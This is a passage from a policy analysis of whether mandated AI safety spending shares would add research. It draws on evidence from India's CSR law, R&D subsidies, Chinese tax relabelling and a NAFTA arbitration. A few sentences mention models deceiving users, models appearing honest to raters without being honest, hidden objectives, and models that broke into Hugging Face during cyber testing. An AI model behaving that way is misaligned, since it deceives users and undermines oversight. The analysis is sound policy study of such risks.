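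The Indian evidence is more useful than the foundation evidence because spending began to bunch at 2 percent when the law arrived, and nothing else made 2 percent attractive. Stopping at the minimum also does less harm when a foundation does it, because money it doesn't pay out this year stays in the endowment for charity later. If developer C cuts its safety budget, it can use the compute to make its models more powerful.

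### From Indian companies to AI developers

If d is about two thirds, as both sets of Indian figures suggest, a floor of 10 percent would still raise the total in the example of the three AI developers. C would give up about 6.7 of its 10 excess units and settle at 13.3, while A and B would add 12 units between them, for a net gain of 5.3. The gain would disappear if more than about 44 percent of the work that A and B added was relabelled. A floor of 5 percent would lower the total even with no relabelling. It would add only 3 units at A, and if B and C gave up two thirds of their combined excess of 16, the total would fall by 7.7. The AI Futures Project's plan to start at about 5 percent therefore has a serious problem, unless the rule keeps high spenders from cutting back.

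AI developers differ from Indian companies in ways that could make d smaller. India deliberately excluded from CSR any spending that benefits the company itself, so a company that cut its CSR budget lost little except reputation. In the earlier example, though, 12 of C's 20 units went to testing and securing its own models, which C would do whatever the law required. If C cut only the other 8 units by two thirds, it would still spend 14.7, and a floor of 10 would raise total spending by 6.7. A floor of 5 would still lower the total, because C would cut 5.3 units while A added only 3.

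A legislature could also copy India's definition and count only research that is useful beyond the developer's own products. C's qualifying spending would then be 8 units instead of 20. With a floor of 10, C would no longer be a high spender and would have to add 2 units. Whether C meets a floor can depend on the definition as much as on the percentage. The drawback is that A's testing of its own models would not count, even though this may be the most urgent work at the least careful developer.

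Unlike the Indian companies, C is in a race, so it has more to gain from a rule that binds A and B. Many of India's leading donors opposed the law, and there is little sign that it protected them from rivals who gave less. They may not have needed protection, since a rival that gave nothing to charity saved only a small part of its profit. C might therefore cut much less than the Indian companies did.

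The small number of AI developers makes the result harder to predict. In India, most companies had been giving little or nothing, so the total could rise a great deal even as high spenders cut back. Suppose there were only three companies with equal profits, one of them a high spender, and that they behaved like the average companies in Tantri's figures. Without the law they would spend 6.8, 0.7 and 0.7 percent of profit, for a total of 8.2 percent of one company's profit. With the law they would spend 3.6, 2.2 and 2.2 percent, for a total of 8, so spending would fall slightly even though the same reactions went with a large increase across India.

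If three equal companies followed the figures for the largest Indian companies, which had been only slightly above the minimum, their total would rise from 4.3 to 5.2. So the most important thing to know about a small industry is how far its high spenders are above the proposed minimum, and nobody outside the AI companies knows this for AI developers.

Weak enforcement limits the increases by low spenders more than the cuts by high spenders. Indian companies that had been above 2 percent cut back even though the rule was hardly enforced, since they didn't need to be forced to spend less. Companies below 2 percent did need to be forced to spend more, and in the first two years the average covered company got only halfway to the target. If a required safety share were weakly audited, C could at first make its full reduction while A and B made only part of their increases.

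## What research subsidies show about crowding out, and how far it applies

India's law concerned charity, and companies may treat their research budgets differently. The largest body of evidence on research budgets comes from subsidies. Governments have long paid companies to do more research and development (R&D), and since the 1950s economists have studied whether the companies do more or use the money for research they had already planned.

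### Own spending per subsidy dollar

The usual measure of crowding out is the change in a company's own research spending for each dollar of subsidy. Suppose a company plans to spend $100 million of its own money on research and then receives a $20 million grant.

| Own spending after the grant | Total research | Change in own spending per subsidy dollar | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $100 million | −1 | Full crowding out |
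| $90 million | $110 million | −0.5 | Partial crowding out |
| $100 million | $120 million | 0 | Neutral |
| $110 million | $130 million | +0.5 | Crowding in |

Economists in this field usually use "additionality" only for the last row, so a study that finds "no additionality" may have found that each public dollar paid for a full extra dollar of research. By the definition used for developers A, B and C, additionality in the neutral row is $20 million.

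### Companies that would have grown anyway

As with a required share, nobody can observe what a company would have spent without the subsidy, and comparing its spending with the previous year's or with another company's can badly mislead. Suppose a company spent $100 million on research last year and is about to develop a new product, so it plans to spend $150 million this year. It then wins a $20 million grant and spends $140 million of its own money. The grant has displaced $10 million, or 50 cents per dollar. But the company's own spending is $40 million higher than last year, and $40 million higher than that of an unsubsidised company that stayed at $100 million. Either comparison would suggest that each public dollar brought in $2 of private money.

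Agencies tend to choose this kind of company. Wallsten's *The R&D Boondoggle* describes how US officials had to pick proposals for technical merit and commercial promise, which private investors also look for. An official who funded riskier work would have had more failures to explain. The official evaluations made the problem worse because they surveyed only companies that had won grants, and a company hoping for another grant has little reason to admit it didn't need the last one.

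Researchers have several ways to reduce this bias. With *matching*, they pair each subsidised company with an unsubsidised one of similar size, industry and research history. They can match only on what the data record, and few datasets record that a company is about to develop a new product. With *difference-in-differences*, they compare changes in spending between the two groups, as researchers did in India. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups, but not of one that arises in the same year as the grant, such as the new product in the example.

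A *cut-off design* compares applicants ranked just above and just below an agency's funding cut-off. If an agency funds the 50 highest-scoring proposals, numbers 50 and 51 are probably almost equally good, so any later difference between them is mostly due to the grant. Wallsten proposed such a comparison and urged agencies to publish the names of near-winners, the applicants who narrowly missed funding. If near-winners usually found private money, the winners probably would have too. But the method measures the effect only on borderline applicants. The strongest applicants are more likely to have gone ahead without a grant, so the method could make a programme look better than it is.

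The choice of method can reverse a study's finding on crowding out. Marino, Lhuillery and colleagues (2016), in *Additionality or crowding-out?*, combined matching with difference-in-differences on French companies from 1993 to 2009. Public support seemed to bring in a lot of private research when they compared levels of spending. But they found notable crowding out when they compared growth in spending, as Dimos, Pugh and colleagues (2022) point out in *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies*. Marino and colleagues trusted the growth figures more, and concluded that French subsidies had either brought in no extra private research or displaced some.

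### Two early studies with opposite results

Wallsten (2000) studied the US Small Business Innovation Research programme and found that its grants displaced private research spending dollar for dollar. Each award was worth about $500,000 and was associated with a fall of about $530,000 in the company's own research spending. To deal with selection, he used the requirement that agencies spend their whole budget for the programme. A company is more likely to win if an agency with a large budget covers its field, for reasons unrelated to the company's own plans.

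This result is less precise than "dollar for dollar" suggests. Wallsten's statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 15 cents to about $2 of displacement per grant dollar. He had data on 513 companies but could use only the 81 listed on a stock exchange, because only they had to disclose research spending. Listed companies can raise money more easily than most small businesses, so they may have needed the grants less.

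Israel's Office of the Chief Scientist typically paid half the budget of an approved project, and the company paid the other half. If the project succeeded, the company repaid the grant out of royalties. If every subsidised project had been new, each public dollar would have added one dollar of private spending. Lach (2000), in *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?*, estimated that it added 41 cents in the long run. He attributes the shortfall to projects that would have gone ahead without a subsidy, and to companies closing or slowing other projects once they had committed to the subsidised one, perhaps because scientists and engineers were scarce.

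Lach's reasoning allows a rough estimate of how much subsidy money went to projects that companies had already planned. Each subsidy dollar adds a dollar of company spending if it goes to a new project, but removes a dollar if it goes to a planned one, because the company now pays half of what it would have paid in full. If companies changed nothing else, an average increase of 41 cents per subsidy dollar means that about 70 percent of the money went to new projects and 30 percent to planned ones.

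In the journal version, Lach (2002) reported that a subsidy of one shekel led small companies to spend 11 more shekels of their own, while large companies may have cut their own spending slightly. Because most of the money went to large companies, the average increase was only 0.23 shekels, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### What the reviews conclude

David, Hall and Toole (1999) reviewed 35 years of studies and called the findings "ambivalent". Later reviewers had far more studies, and full crowding out now looks unusual. In *Assessing the Effect of Public Subsidies on Firm R&D Investment*, Zúñiga-Vicente, Alonso-Borrego and colleagues (2014) found that about 60 percent of 77 studies reported a rise in companies' own spending. *The Effects of R&D Subsidies and Publicly Performed R&D on Business R&D* (2021) also reports a rise in most studies, partial crowding out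 in a minority, and full crowding out only in small parts of the samples.

Ugur and Trushin (2022), in *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies*, report that 40 to 45 percent of the estimates in earlier reviews showed either crowding out or no clear effect. Crowding out alone was less common. In one review of 74 studies that they describe, 38 found crowding in, 17 crowding out and 19 no clear effect. Of the 347 subsidy estimates that Dimos and colleagues collected, only 8.4 percent showed statistically significant crowding out. Many of the unclear results may come from samples too small to detect a modest effect.

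Counting studies gives weak ones as much influence as strong ones and ignores unpublished results. A meta-regression tries to correct for both problems. Dimos and Pugh (2016) applied one to 52 studies in *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*. They rejected crowding out but found no evidence of substantial additionality, so the typical subsidy is close to the neutral row of the table.

Six years later, Dimos and colleagues estimated that each public dollar brings in 7.5 cents of private research. They found that a 1 percent rise in public support raises a company's own spending by about 0.015 percent. Support is about a fifth of what these companies spend themselves, so they divided 0.015 by 0.2 to get 0.075. The calculation relies on 56 estimates from nine studies, six of subsidies and three of tax credits. A simpler version of their model, which holds the effect constant over time, gives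 a rise of 0.003 percent for subsidies, or 1.5 cents per dollar. Both estimates are small and positive, which matters more than the exact number of cents.

Other estimates are much larger. ITIF (2020), a think tank that favours public research funding, quotes an OECD study in which a public dollar led to $1.70 of research, including 70 cents of private money. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) deals with selection by using changes in defence budgets, which governments make mostly for military reasons. In its data on industries in OECD countries and on French firms, a 10 percent rise in government-funded research led to about 4.3 percent more private research. If public money were again a fifth of private spending, each extra public dollar would lead to more than $2 of private research.

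| | Change in own research per public dollar |
|---|---|
| Wallsten, 81 US companies | −$1.06 |
| Dimos and colleagues, nine studies | +$0.075 |
| Lach, average in the journal version | +0.23 (not statistically different from zero) |
| Lach, long-run average in the working paper | +$0.41 |
| OECD figure quoted by ITIF | +$0.70 |

Some of this spread probably arises because the methods measure different effects. If a subsidised company's discoveries help its unsubsidised rivals to do more research, comparing the companies misses that gain because research has risen at both, but data on the whole industry include it. Defence contracts also differ from small-business grants, since a company that develops a weapon for the government may expect to sell the government many more of them.

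### Which companies respond

Ugur and Trushin studied 43,650 British firms from 1998 to 2012. Subsidies raised research spending at small and young firms, and at firms that did relatively little research for their industry. The subsidies had no significant effect at large, old or research-intensive firms, which received over 85 percent of the money. Those firms were already doing about as much research as they found profitable, so they had little reason to do more. They also knew much better than the funding agency how productive their research was, which helped them obtain generous support for little extra research effort.

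This agrees with Lach's results for Israel, but other studies suggest the opposite. Marino and colleagues found more displacement at French companies with fewer than 100 workers, though their data left out manufacturers with fewer than 20. Dimos and colleagues found weak signs that subsidies do less for small firms and some evidence that they do less for high-tech firms.

OpenAI and Anthropic are young, like the firms that respond to subsidies, but they are also very large and do an enormous amount of research. Their size and the amount of research they do probably matter more than their age. Small firms respond to subsidies largely because they can't borrow enough for projects they already want to do. A developer with billions of dollars that spends 2 percent on safety could afford to spend more but has chosen not to, and a modest grant is unlikely to change that.

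The effect of subsidies also depends on the kind of research. Ugur and Trushin found that subsidies had more effect on applied and experimental work than on basic research, where the effect was small or absent, although some earlier studies found the opposite. A 1982 American study listed by Zúñiga-Vicente and colleagues found that government funding was associated with more private spending on development but less on basic research. Companies can therefore move away from the most uncertain work without total spending falling. Much safety research is uncertain in this way, including attempts to understand how a model produces its answers.

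### What changes when the company has to pay

The per-dollar figures for subsidies can't be applied directly to a required share, because a subsidy gives a company money that can replace its own and a required share doesn't. A 0 on the subsidy scale means the company's own spending didn't change, which is a decent result because the public dollar still paid for a dollar of research. Under a required share, a developer whose own spending hasn't changed has added no research.

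Suppose the government gives 8 units to developer A, which spends 2 of its own on safety. Even if A stops spending its own money, its safety research rises from 2 units to 8. If the government gives the same 8 units to developer C, which spends 20, C can cut its own spending to 12 and leave the total unchanged. The more a company already spends, the more a subsidy can displace. If the government instead requires each developer to spend at least 10 units, A has to find the other 8 itself. C gets no new money to replace its own, so it would cut back only for other reasons, such as a weaker signal or fear of a higher floor. Subsidy studies don't measure those reactions, so the Indian data remain the better guide to how far high spenders cut back.

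If the law makes C's rivals publish, C can use their findings for free. The nearest equivalent is research in universities and government laboratories, where the evidence is against the ceiling argument. ITIF estimates that each public dollar leads to 10 to 30 cents of extra private research, and the 2021 survey also concludes that public research stimulates private research. At those rates, 12 published units from A and B would lead C to add 1.2 to 3.6 units instead of cutting. But a university discovery often gives companies a product to develop, while a published method for testing models may give C nothing to sell. Companies might even avoid a field where others will soon publish the results.

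Subsidy studies are more directly useful on work that companies had planned anyway. Lach's figures imply that such work made up about 30 percent of what Israel subsidised, even though companies had to apply project by project. A developer required to raise its safety spending has the same reason to count projects it already funds under another heading as safety research. If such projects made up 30 percent of the 12 units that A and B add, their real increase would be 8.4 units. If C also cut two thirds of its excess, as Indian high spenders did, the net gain from a floor of 10 would be 1.7 units, compared with 5.3 if all 12 units were new work.

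Large companies are the most able to do this because they run hundreds of projects, some of which will fit any definition, and they know their plans far better than a regulator does. But a large company can ignore a subsidy that doesn't interest it, while it must comply with a law. Large companies' weak response to subsidies is therefore a stronger argument against relying on grants and credits for safety research than against requiring it.

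The American programme that Wallsten studied is also a required share, but it applies to government agencies. Since 1983, the law has made every agency with a large budget for outside research set aside a percentage of it for small companies, starting at 0.2 percent and reaching 2.5 percent by 2000. The agencies spent over $1 billion a year this way, and by Wallsten's estimate the grants he could study added no research. The agencies complied, but they had good reason to fund safe, commercially attractive proposals, and nobody checked whether the work would have happened without the grants. An auditor who checks only the percentage spent under a required safety share would miss the same problem.

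Companies could also make room for qualifying work by cutting other safety work, much as Israeli companies slowed unsubsidised projects. If a law counted only published research, a developer might move people from monitoring its own models to writing papers. Its reported share would rise while its total safety effort stayed the same.

Subsidizing required research would bring back the problem of crowding out. If A has to spend 10 units anyway, a 25 percent tax credit on that spending mostly pays A for obeying the law. In France, displacement was greater among companies that received research tax credits as well as grants.

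### When money raises pay instead of research

Even if companies spend every required dollar on new safety research, they may get less research than they pay for. Goolsbee (1998) points out in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that most research spending goes on salaries and that the number of scientists changes little when pay rises. So when the government spends more on research, much of the increase goes to higher pay for the same people. His data covered about 17,700 scientists and engineers from 1968 to 1994.

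Pay rose most in fields close to the military, which received much of the federal money. It rose for aeronautical and electrical engineers but not for civil or mining engineers, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalist's account of the research. Goolsbee estimated that ignoring the effect on pay makes research policy look 30 to 50 percent more effective than it is. He also found that companies with no federal funding had to pay the higher salaries, so they could afford fewer researchers.

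A required safety share could do the same to C. Suppose that safety research consists entirely of salaries and that a 1 percent rise in pay attracts 1 percent more safety researchers. A and B raise their spending to 10 units each and C stays at 20, so the total goes from 28 to 40. Pay and the number of researchers each rise by about 20 percent. The 40 units now buy only as much research as 33.5 units did before, so the real gain is 5.5 units instead of 12. C's 20 units buy only what 16.7 did before, so C gets about a sixth less research from the same budget. If higher pay attracted nobody new, the real gain would be zero, because A and B would only have hired researchers away from C.

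Goolsbee's own range is less severe. If the 12 units overstate the real increase by 30 to 50 percent, the real increase is between 8 and 9.2 units. Moretti and colleagues found that the extra private research in their data came with more research jobs, not only higher pay. People can train for a growing field within a few years, so the effect on pay should be largest just after a law takes effect. A floor that rises on a published schedule would give them time to train.

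AI developers can also staff safety research by moving people from capability research, as Anthropic did in late 2026, without persuading anyone to change profession. Aeronautical engineering had no such source of staff. This makes the supply of safety researchers more flexible than the supply of scientists as a whole. But a skilled engineer who moves to safety may need a long time to learn which problems are worth working on, so the quality of the added research is less certain.

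### When AI agents do the research

Goolsbee's argument depends on salaries being most of the cost. If AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, do much of the research, most of the cost will be compute. None of the subsidy studies covers that situation, but David and Hall (2000), in *Heart of Darkness*, offer a way to think about it. They separate the effect of public money on the supply and price of research inputs from the effect of the knowledge the research produces. Compute is an input, as scientists are, but it differs in two ways that matter here.

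The same chips can run agents that do safety research or capability research, so a safety requirement can't raise the price of chips for safety research alone. If chips become more expensive, the price rises equally for both kinds of research, and a 10 percent share of compute spending still buys 10 percent of the compute. If the law sets the share in chips instead of dollars, prices don't affect it. C would keep all 20 of its units, whereas in the salary example it lost 3.3.

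The total supply of compute is also limited in the short run, because new chip factories and data centres take years to build. Suppose A, B and C have 100 units of compute each and can't get more. If their combined use for safety research rises from 28 units to 40, the amount left for everything else falls from 272 to 260.

Whether that loss is harmful depends on what the other work was. David and Hall ask whether it is always bad for public research to displace private research, and point out that companies in a race may do more of some kinds of research than is good for society. They add that theorists have discussed such cases much more than anyone has documented them. People who think the race to build powerful AI is one of these cases would see the loss of the 12 units as a benefit if they came from capability research.

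A and B might instead maintain their other work by buying more compute. A had 98 units for purposes other than safety. To keep them and still meet a 10 percent floor, it would need 108.9 units in total, and B would need 104.4. If the world's supply is fixed, those 13.3 extra units must come from other users. Frontier developers can outbid almost anyone, so universities and nonprofits that rent compute would probably lose some of it, including some they were using for safety research. If rents rose by 20 percent, a nonprofit with a fixed budget would lose a sixth of its compute. This loss wouldn't appear in any developer's reported share. The AI Futures Project's option of letting developers meet the floor by donating compute to nonprofits would offset some of the loss.

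Developers that use agents also still need skilled people to choose the problems, notice when an agent's result is convincing but wrong, and decide whether a finding is good enough to rely on. If there are few such people, a higher compute floor will produce more results than they can check, and developers will compete for them by raising their pay, so Goolsbee's effect would return in a narrower form. A developer could meet its floor in full by running agents around the clock, and nobody competent might have read a large part of the output.

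## Whether the research that gets counted is new work

China's InnoCom programme is the closest thing to a measured research share. It cuts a company's profit tax if the company spends more than a set fraction of its sales on research. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) used tax records to estimate how much of the research that companies reported was real. A company can ignore InnoCom and pay the normal tax rate, while an AI developer that ignored a required safety share would be breaking the law. But in both cases a company gains by reporting a figure just over the threshold, whether or not the research is new.

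### Research at the threshold in China

Before 2008, a company had to spend at least 5 percent of its sales on research to have its profits taxed at 15 percent instead of 33. In 2008 the government lowered the normal rate to 25 percent, kept the reduced rate at 15, and replaced the single spending threshold with three that depended on the company's size. Companies also had to sell high-tech products, employ enough graduates and pass a special audit.

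| Annual sales (yuan) | Research required, as a share of sales | Rise in reported research, 2011 | Drop in other administrative costs at the threshold, as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million | 6 percent | 10 percent | 1.4 percent |
| 50 to 200 million | 4 percent | 17 percent | 1.3 percent |
| Over 200 million | 3 percent | 25 percent | 0.8 percent |

The third column is an average over all the companies close enough to the threshold to respond, including many that didn't. Even among large companies, at least half of those that could have joined didn't.

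The companies bunched at the thresholds, and the thresholds almost certainly caused it. Small companies bunched only at 6 percent, medium ones only at 4 and large ones only at 3. Large foreign-owned companies, which already paid low tax rates before 2008, did not bunch then. After the reform ended those low rates, they began to bunch at 3 percent like other large companies.

Bunching shows that companies changed what they reported, which they could do by hiring engineers or by relabeling other costs as research. Chinese accounting rules put research under administrative expenses, next to office salaries, travel and equipment, which let researchers tell the two apart. A company's other administrative costs should fall by the amount it relabels, but should stay the same if it only does more research. Chen and colleagues found that these costs fell sharply exactly at each threshold. At large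 companies the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the 3 percent they had to report. The drop did not appear when the researchers tested each group against another group's threshold.

The researchers found no sign that companies understated their sales to make their research look proportionally larger, or overstated them to qualify for a lower threshold. Inventing research expenses outright was difficult because the tax office held invoices from both sides of each transaction.

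The companies that chose to join were not typical, so the raw drop isn't a reliable estimate of relabelling. The researchers therefore built a model in which each company weighs the tax cut against the cost of real research and the risk of being caught relabelling, and fitted it to data on large companies. On average, 24.2 percent of the research that participating companies reported was relabelled, ranging from about 4 percent near the low end to 42 percent near the high end. Real research also rose, by 16.4 percent at the median company.

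Putting 24.2 percent into the formula for the three AI developers would be a mistake, because it is a share of everything the companies reported, including research they would have done without the programme, while *r* is a share of the increase alone. The two shares can be very different, as the example of a company that reports 100 units at the threshold shows.

| | Without the programme | With the programme |
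|---|---|---|
| Real research | 65 | 76 |
| Relabelled costs | 0 | 24 |
| Reported research | 65 | 100 |

Of the 35-unit rise in the reported figure, 24 units, or nearly 70 percent, are relabelled. This calculation is rough because it combines an average with a median, but a more exact one probably wouldn't bring *r* anywhere near a quarter. At 70 percent, A and B would add fewer than 4 real units of the 12 that a floor of 10 requires from them. If C also cut two thirds of its excess, as India's high spenders did, total safety research would fall by about 3 units.

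A duty could lead AI developers to relabel more than the companies in InnoCom did. The companies that joined InnoCom were 13.5 percent more productive than those that could have joined and didn't, and found it easier to expand their research. In the model, companies with few good research projects relabel more, and a duty would force them to take part. Relabelling also grew with the size of the reward: with the threshold at 6 percent, lowering the special tax rate from 21 to 10 percent raised the relabelled fraction by almost 10 percentage points. A large fine for missing a required safety share might have the same effect unless the fine for false reporting was larger.

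On the other hand, a regulator would have only a few frontier developers to watch, so it could examine each one far more closely than it could thousands of manufacturers. Chen and colleagues found that where relabelling is common, a threshold can produce real research more cheaply than an ordinary tax credit, because inspectors can concentrate on the companies that claim to have passed it.

Some of the apparent relabelling may also have been honest. A company that starts paying attention to its research budget may find projects it had wrongly filed under office costs, or it may really cut administration to pay for research. The researchers repeated their estimates assuming that a quarter of the drop had such honest causes, and the results hardly changed.

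The programme still had some value. They estimate that doubling real research raises a company's productivity by 9 percent, which is in line with studies from richer countries. They calculate that InnoCom pays for itself if companies also gain enough from each other's research, and they note that earlier studies often find gains that large. A safety share could likewise be worthwhile even with a good deal of relabelling, provided that C doesn't cut back.

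The test for relabelling could work for AI even though there are too few developers to show bunching. Suppose that in the quarter when the law takes effect, developer A reports that the share of its compute used for safety rose by 4 percentage points and the share used for product testing fell by 4. An auditor would have good reason to ask what A had moved from one category to the other. But the auditor can see this change only if A had to report all its uses of compute, under fixed headings, before the law took effect.

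### What two oil companies would have done anyway

In 2004 the board that regulates oil production off Newfoundland, in eastern Canada, adopted guidelines requiring oil projects to spend set amounts on research, education and training in the province. Mobil and Murphy Oil, which owned parts of the Hibernia and Terra Nova projects, brought a claim under the North American Free Trade Agreement, which limits what a government may demand of foreign investors. Two of the three arbitrators decided in the companies' favour, but the companies were entitled to compensation only for research they would not have done without the guidelines. The arbitrators therefore had to estimate additionality project by project. ICSID's *Award* (2015), issued through the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, describes their method.

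The baseline was unclear because the companies had been under a general obligation to do research since before 2004, but no rule had set an amount. They also hadn't recorded at the time which projects they were starting only because of the guidelines. The arbitrators put the burden of proof on the companies and asked for "reasonable certainty" that each project was new.

Canada argued that any research that met the needs of the oil projects, for instance by making them safer or helping them produce more oil, was ordinary business. The arbitrators didn't accept this as a general rule. A sensible company that has to spend money on research will look for research it can use. A Mobil witness said the company was looking for work that might be of some benefit "even if it is unnecessary". An AI developer may likewise get some use out of safety research that it would never have paid for voluntarily,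 so usefulness alone doesn't show that the research would have been done anyway.

Timing was better evidence. The arbitrators were more willing to treat a project as new if it began around 2009 or 2010, when the companies started to comply in earnest, or came out of an industry workshop where people had discussed how to comply. They rejected one project from 2010 partly because the companies had called it "Phase II" of work begun in 2007 in their own documents. They accepted another partly because its results were open to competitors, which was unusual for the companies' research. Of 16 disputed items, they accepted at least 11 and rejected at least three.

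But some of the research that was new to Mobil and Murphy already existed. Petro-Canada, another part-owner of Terra Nova, had paid for one programme since 1998. In 2009 the programme's funding doubled and all the owners began to share the cost. The arbitrators accepted the claimants' contributions as new because neither company had paid before, although half of the programme's money only replaced what Petro-Canada had been spending. The companies had also moved another project to Newfoundland because only work done in the province counted. They claimed only the cost of the move. The guidelines had certainly caused that cost, but moving a project doesn't add any research.

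AI developers could produce both effects. A developer might replace a foundation as the funder of a nonprofit's safety project, or a multinational might move its safety team to the country where the team's research counts toward the requirement. Either change would look like new spending to a regulator that saw only one company or one country.

The companies had also spent less than the guidelines required, and they wanted compensation for the amount they still owed. At Terra Nova, the arbitrators awarded nothing for this because a large project that the companies had already planned was about to cover it. At Hibernia, the arbitrators assumed that the missing spending would include the same share of new research as the spending the companies had counted in recent years. If 60 percent of the counted research was new, for example, they would assume that 60 percent of the missing amount would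 be new. The real percentages are blacked out in the published award. A regulator could use the same method for AI, but only over a short period, since the ratio for 2026 would be little help in estimating the ratio for 2029.

Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA* page reports that the companies, which had claimed C$66 million, received C$13.9 million (Mobil) and C$3.4 million (Murphy), plus interest. That is about a quarter of the claim, but it doesn't measure how much of the research was new. The award left out the amount still owed at Terra Nova, and the arbitrators deducted a tax credit worth 32 percent of eligible research because the companies had already received that money from the government.

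The case took more than seven years from the first notice to the award, including a year's pause for settlement talks. At that speed, a ruling on whether a developer's safety research in 2027 was new would arrive in 2034. The award didn't end the dispute, because the guidelines stayed in force. UNCTAD's *Mobil v. Canada (II)* records a second claim over spending from 2012 to 2015. Canada again objected to individual items, including, in *Canada's Counter-Memorial, Appendix A* (2016), the cost of developing a course for engineers on Arctic projects.

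The case did have one advantage over a required safety share, which is that the companies gained from showing that research was new and Canada gained from showing the opposite. Under a law that only counts spending, a developer that has reached its percentage has no reason to ask which of its projects are new, and the regulator may be happy to report full compliance. Brazil also imposes research obligations on its electricity and oil companies, but a figure for what they spend would show only whether they had complied, not what they would have spent anyway.

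### Four kinds of safety work

A developer that has to reach a percentage can choose among many activities that someone might reasonably call safety. Counting one of them adds research only if the developer wouldn't have done it anyway for commercial reasons. Its effect on the world's safety also depends on how much it improves the models' capabilities. Nobody has measured either factor for the main kinds of AI safety work, so what follows is judgement.

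Developers have good commercial reasons to monitor models in use, particularly after something has gone wrong. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, attributes OpenAI's slowdown in August to the Hugging Face breach and to internal tests that left the company unable to rule out that its next model posed a "critical" cyber risk. No law required the monitoring that followed. But at a developer that has had no such warning, a requirement might lead to monitoring before the first serious incident.

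Most monitoring is also operation rather than research. Designing a better way to catch a model that is deceiving its users is research, but continuing to run the same system teaches very little. If the law counted both, the compute used to run monitoring could fill the required share. At the overhead OpenAI reported, a developer that monitored 56 percent of its other compute would reach a floor of 10 percent without doing any research. Monitoring all of it would bring the developer only to about 17 percent, so it couldn't meet a floor of 25 percent through monitoring alone.

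The direct effect on capabilities is small, but there are indirect effects. Records of a model's failures are useful for training the next model, and a developer with good monitoring can let its agents work longer unsupervised.

**Training models to follow instructions** is the easiest category to abuse. After its initial training, a language model mostly continues whatever text it receives. Further training teaches it to answer questions and do what people ask, which is also what customers pay for. This is literally alignment, since it makes the model behave as people intend, but every developer would do nearly all of it without a law. Suppose A spends 8 units on this training and has never counted them as safety research. If the definition includes them, A's total rises from 2 units to 10 and it meets the floor immediately.

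Some related work is much less profitable. For example, a model may learn to give answers that look honest to the people rating it, without being honest. Finding out when this happens could delay a product and may not make it more pleasant to use. A definition could include research on such failures and exclude the routine training, but the same team often does both, sometimes in the same experiment.

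Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to find out how it produces its answers. The commercial case for this work is weaker, because most customers care whether an answer is right and not how the model got there. A developer that did little safety research before the law would probably be adding new work by hiring an interpretability team. At a developer that already had such a team, the same work would be part of the baseline, so a regulator can't use a list of approved topics to determine which research is additional. Interpretability can also improve capabilities, since someone who finds out why a model fails at a task may be able to fix the problem.

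**Cybersecurity.** A developer's models are worth a lot of money, so the developer will pay to protect them from ordinary thieves and competitors. It has less reason to pay for protection against foreign governments, because much of the harm from such a theft would fall on other people. The AI Futures Project considers American developers far from secure against such attackers. The extra spending needed to defend against them is therefore likely to be additional, while spending on passwords, software updates and routine audits is not.

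Defensive security doesn't usually make a model more powerful, but research into models' cyber skills can. Constantin notes that the models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested for offensive cyber skills. Testing for a dangerous skill is clearly safety work. Training a model to find weaknesses so that defenders can fix them is harder to classify, because attackers can use the same model.

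A regulator could exclude instruction training and routine security from the count with fair confidence. Other research would be much harder to judge, because whether it is new work depends on the developer, the year and the purpose of the particular experiment. The developer knows these details but has a stake in how its research is classified.

### Requiring publication instead of judging purpose

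The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and doubts that a regulator could separate the two. Gan similarly writes that safety research is hard for outsiders to tell from capability research, at least compared with what they can verify about compute. Compute is easy to detect and count, and a cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one.

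The group proposes that auditors check whether the developer has published the work, not whether it deserves to be called safety. Developers would have to publish the code and results for everything they ran on the required compute, apart from exceptions approved in advance, which might include code that reveals how their models are built. A researcher who wanted to hold back more could appeal to outside auditors, who would see the full records and have instructions to make sure that any progress on capabilities was published.

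Suppose a better training method is worth 10 units to a developer that keeps it secret, but only 2 if its rivals have it too. The developer will use its ordinary research compute, rather than the safety share, to look for that method. The auditor doesn't have to understand the method to keep it out of the safety share, since the developer does that itself.

The same incentive would prevent much of the relabelling described above. To count its instruction training as safety research, a developer would have to publish the data and methods behind its main product. In the Chinese model, companies relabel less when relabelling costs them more, and having to publish raises that cost most for the most commercially valuable work.

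Requiring publication solves only part of the problem, because the developer still has to spend the required compute on something. If a published training method is still worth 2 units to the developer and a published safety result is worth only 1, it will choose the training method. Publication removes that temptation only if it destroys most of the method's value to the developer. That is likely if the developer cares mainly about its lead, since a discovery that helps everyone equally leaves the lead unchanged. It is less likely if the method works best with the developer's own chips and data, or if the developer can use it for six months before it has to publish. A law would therefore need a short deadline for publication.

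When a developer publishes capability work, everyone gets it, including developers in other countries. This is one reason the AI Futures Project would apply the rule only to the safety share if the United States acted alone. It prefers openness about all AI research as part of an international agreement.

Publication also doesn't show whether safety research is new. If C already publishes 8 units of research a year, those 8 units pass the test and add nothing. The arbitrators in Canada could treat open results as a sign that a project was new because oil companies rarely shared their research. Safety researchers at AI companies publish some of their work voluntarily, so the same inference would often be wrong. The rule mainly guards against companies passing off capability work and product development as safety research. A regulator would still need figures from before the law to find out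 how much research the law had added.

### The work that developers would keep out

The group admits that its rule has a drawback. A developer may not want to use its latest code and methods in experiments that it has to publish, because publication would reveal them to competitors. Its researchers might then test a safety technique on an older or simpler model. Even if the technique reliably exposes hidden objectives in that model, they won't know whether it works on the one the developer is about to release, which may be larger and trained in a different way. The published research could be honest, new and well done but still be of little use for the most dangerous models.

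The largest loss would be in the research that most needs to stay close to the product. In an earlier example, C spent 12 of its 20 units on testing and securing its own models and 8 on research that others could use. If the law required at least 25 units of published research, C would need another 17. In the worst case, it would get 12 of them by ending its private work. Its total would rise from 20 to 25 units, so the law would appear to have added 5, but nobody would be testing C's own models. C has strong reasons not to go that far, though it might still cut private work that is useful but not urgent.

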